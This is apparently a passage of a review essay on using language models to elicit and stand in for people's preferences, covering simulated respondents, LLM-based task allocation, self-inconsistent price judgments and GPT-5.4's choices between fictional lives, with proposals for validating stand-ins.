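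Training starts with a written profile of a film viewer. One profile includes favourite genres, directors and kinds of humour, and records a limited interest in animated musical dramas. Gemini 2.0, a large Google model, sorts the entries from general to specific and writes questions that the entries would answer. The software then deletes the entries step by step, starting with the most specific. In this profile, it deletes the entry on animated musical dramas first, then the directors, and the genres last.

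Each deletion creates a training example. The input is what remains of the profile, and the correct output is the question that would recover the deleted entry. If the directors were deleted, the correct output is a question about which directors the viewer enjoys. Gemma, a smaller Google model, learns from these examples to reverse the process. It starts with an empty profile and generates questions about broad topics such as genre and decade, then moves towards details such as special effects.

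In the main test, a second Gemma model played the viewer. It had the full profile and looked up the answer to each question, or reported no preference if it found nothing relevant. After up to ten questions, the researchers compared the rebuilt profile with the original using ROUGE and BLEU, which measure shared wording on a scale from 0 to 1. Training the questioner raised ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49.

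The study reports no test in which a person answered the questions. A language model wrote even the profiles, using people's film ratings. The scores therefore show that the trained model asks about things the profiles contain. A real viewer may care about something that no profile mentions, such as whether a film suits their children, but asking about it would not raise a questioner's score on this test.

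The scores also depended on which model answered the questions. When Montazeralghaem and colleagues kept the questioner the same but replaced an untrained Gemini respondent with the trained Gemma one, the scores rose, because Gemini sometimes failed to find answers in the profile. This improvement came entirely from changing the respondent, and a developer can't replace or retrain real users.

Giving the questioner its earlier questions as well as the answers may still be useful with people, because it reduced repeated questions, which participants in the OPEN study had complained about. This helped only the trained questioner. The untrained one also repeated itself less, but its new questions were less useful and its score fell.

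### Simulated personas in the GATE study

Li and colleagues tested their questioning methods on both people and simulated respondents to compare the results. GPT-4 simulated the respondents by answering as various personas. For questions about online articles, each persona had a short biography, such as a junior surgeon who runs marathons and learns languages. For questions about stealing bread, it had an ethical doctrine, such as Kantianism or utilitarianism. For questions about email addresses, it had an exact pattern that valid addresses must follow.

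The methods that worked better with personas generally also worked better with people for articles and email addresses, but not for stealing bread. Li and colleagues suggest that a single prompt may not capture the subtleties of moral reasoning.

The match on the other two topics was only in which methods did best, so it doesn't show that any persona answered as a particular person would. The comparison also covered few methods, with at most six for articles and four for email addresses.

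Simulations can leave out human forgetfulness. An email persona with an exact pattern can't forget about university addresses, as one participant apparently did when writing a rule that allowed only .com and co.uk. A question that reminded people of such cases would help them without improving the persona's answers.

Personas are better suited to ruling out weak designs before a study with people. Li and colleagues used them to compare three ways of picking real articles for participants to judge. The three did about equally well, so the researchers tested only one on people.

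### Leaving the comparisons to a model

A language model can also answer for a real person instead of helping them with hard questions. The person describes their tastes in their own words, and the model then answers the structured questions.

University course allocation shows why an AI stand-in is attractive. Students take several courses at once, and the value of one can depend on the others. A student choosing five courses out of 25 has 53,130 possible combinations. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model as the student's stand-in. *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs* (Rusak, Manning and Horton, 2025) places this work among studies that rely mostly on simulations or small samples. Such studies can show that an allocation system works well with a stand-in's answers, but they provide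 little evidence that the answers match what students want.

Rusak and colleagues tested whether people can convey their tastes in a short paragraph. They asked 781 online workers to write advice for a friend who would choose paid tasks for them. One worker wanted tasks that took less than 25 minutes and could be done on a phone, and another ruled out anything that needed a microphone or webcam. The workers then ranked 50 tasks shown in random order.

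A language model used each description to give every task a value between 0 and 1. The value was the model's estimate of the probability p at which the worker would be indifferent between doing the task for certain and taking a lottery, with probability p of getting their favourite task and 1 − p of getting their least favourite. For example, a task worth 0.4 is as attractive as a 40% chance of the favourite and a 60% chance of the least favourite. Most people would find it hard to estimate these probabilities themselves. The favourite came from the worker's own ranking, and the model chose the least favourite from the description.

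The workers' rankings were a poor standard for judging these values because most workers hadn't finished sorting. Putting 50 randomly ordered tasks into a given order takes about 39 moves on average, but the workers' final lists were only about 19 moves from the starting order. Workers concentrated on their favourites and left most of the middle of the list unsorted. MBA students did the same, to a lesser degree, when they ranked 31 projects that would occupy them for a semester.

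The model's order still agreed with the workers' rankings much more than chance, and it agreed more with workers who had moved more tasks (a correlation of −0.38 between moves and disagreements). Rusak and colleagues infer that the unfinished rankings make the model look less accurate than it is. But workers who rank carefully may also describe their tastes carefully, which would produce the same correlation.

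For a better standard, they invited the workers back two days later, and 704 returned. Each worker chose between two or three tasks without knowing how the researchers had picked them. The tasks came from simulated job markets, each with 50 workers, that used three allocation methods:

- Workers took turns in random order, and each got the highest task still available on their own ranking.
- Each worker applied for one task, and a random draw decided between workers who had applied for the same one.
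- Workers spent artificial money on chances of getting tasks, according to the model's values.

When the workers in a market had different tastes, about 45% preferred the task they had applied for and about 35% the one based on their ranking, which leaves about 20% for the one based on the model's values. When tastes overlapped heavily, the share choosing the model-based task rose substantially, but the task based on the worker's own ranking became the most popular. Rusak and colleagues say in their summary that workers prefer the model's matches over simpler alternatives when competition is high, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

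The experiment also can't separate the quality of the descriptions from the quality of the allocation methods, because only the artificial market used the model's values. To separate them, the researchers could run that market once with the model's values and once with values based on the workers' rankings. They would also need to analyse workers who got their favourite task separately, since the model took the favourite from the ranking.

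A short paragraph conveys some of people's tastes, including firm requirements that also apply to tasks nobody has ranked yet. But the study doesn't show that a model given the paragraph represents people better than their own unfinished rankings do.

### Prices that don't add up

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* tested the hope that stand-ins will avoid people's inconsistencies. It used six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model read a description of someone's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels, then answered two kinds of question about prices.

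The first kind asked for the most the person would pay for one item. The second kind presented two items with prices and asked how much the price of one would have to change to make them equally attractive. For example, suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $400 for flight A and $340 for flight B. If A costs $300 and B costs $280, A is $100 below the traveller's maximum and B is $60 below. When the model compares the two flights directly, it should therefore answer that B's price would have to fall by $40.

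The answers often weren't consistent in this way. Depending on the model, the two kinds of question gave significantly different results in 42% to 88% of the 48 comparisons. In 2% to 12.5%, the answers clearly favoured opposite options, so a booking assistant would have chosen differently depending on how its developer asked. These figures use the average of 15 answers to each question, so random variation between answers doesn't explain the conflict.

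The conflict was larger for hotels than for flights and apartments. The researchers looked for the set of values that best fitted each model's answers. These values typically missed the answers by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but by 19% to 45% for hotels. The hotel questions covered only three kinds of room and had a different structure, so hotels may not be harder in general.

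The study had no human respondents, so it can't show which kind of question comes closer to what people want, or whether people would contradict themselves as much. But developers who ask a stand-in only one kind of question may never notice such contradictions. In the study of online workers, for example, every value came from the lottery question.

### Choosing between two lives

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.4's choices with those of a broadly representative sample of Americans. Participants read pairs of fictional life stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. One story follows a woman who tours with her family's folk band, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers varied details such as income and age at death, and the main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. GPT-5.4 chose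 between the same pairs in the role of an adult American. It made its choices before the researchers published the human results, so it couldn't have learned them in training.

The table shows how often each source matched a person's choice. The figures for GPT-5.4 are conversions from the reported correlations.

| Source | Matches with the person's choice |
|---|---|
| Another person | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering immediately | 66% |
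| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% |
| The same person, four weeks later | 74% |

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, partly because its choices were less random. It also tended to pick the life that most people preferred. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answer as if choosing at random 30% of the time, and that without this noise an average of 80% would prefer the same life in each pair. They estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and 92% when it reasoned first.

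Their estimates also imply that a stand-in would match 71% of people's choices if it always picked the majority's preference, and 85% if it always picked the individual's own preference. GPT-5.4 is already close to 71%, so most of the possible improvement would have to come from learning what a particular person wants.

The researchers gave GPT-5.4 that kind of information, starting with each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children. They then added answers to eight questions about attitudes, such as how important a long life is to the person and whether they would work extra for more pay. GPT-5.4 changed many of its choices, but its agreement with people rose by less than 2 percentage points when it answered immediately and fell by less than 2 when it reasoned first. As with the hour-long interviews by Su, Liu and Hu, general facts about a person did little to improve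 the predictions.

When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, the order of the stories affected its choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. Reasoning first weakened this effect and improved its predictions of people's choices, but made some of its trade-offs less accurate. Relative to income, it valued extra years of life 44% more than people did when it answered immediately, and 126% more when it reasoned first.

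### Checking a stand-in against the person

Delegation removes the mistakes people make in individual comparisons but adds new ones. People can leave something important out of their description, and the model can misinterpret what they wrote. Which matters more depends on how much the description covers.

For example, suppose someone answers 80% of comparisons correctly. Their stand-in is right 95% of the time when the description covers the deciding point. Otherwise it picks what most people would want, which is right for this person 60% of the time. If the description covers the deciding point in 70% of comparisons, the stand-in is right 84.5% of the time, so delegating helps. If the description covers it in only half, the stand-in is right 77.5% of the time, and the person would do better answering alone.

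Repeating the questions improves the person's accuracy more than the stand-in's. If the person's mistakes are independent, the majority answer out of three is right about 90% of the time. The stand-in will tend to repeat its mistakes, because it lacks the same information each time. In the life-stories study, GPT-5.4 repeated its choices more than 90% of the time, compared with 74% for people.

A better check is to give people a random sample of the comparisons their stand-in has already answered and have them answer without seeing its answers. Asking them to approve its answers would be easier but less informative, since people in the NORC survey confirmed nearly everything the chatbot suggested. Some comparisons should appear twice to measure how inconsistent the person is, and some should use a different form of question, as in the test with prices.

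The researchers should also run the stand-in with a stranger's description. If it predicts the person's choices as well as it did with their own description, it is only following typical preferences. Either the person's description contains too little about them or the model makes poor use of it. To find out which, the researchers could ask human readers to predict the person's choices from that description. If the readers do better than the model, the model is interpreting the description poorly; otherwise, the description probably lacks the necessary information.

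This would take only hundreds of comparisons. If a stand-in matches people's choices 75% of the time when given their own descriptions and 65% when given a stranger's, about 330 independent comparisons with each kind of description would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten comparisons per person, that means at least 33 people for each kind.
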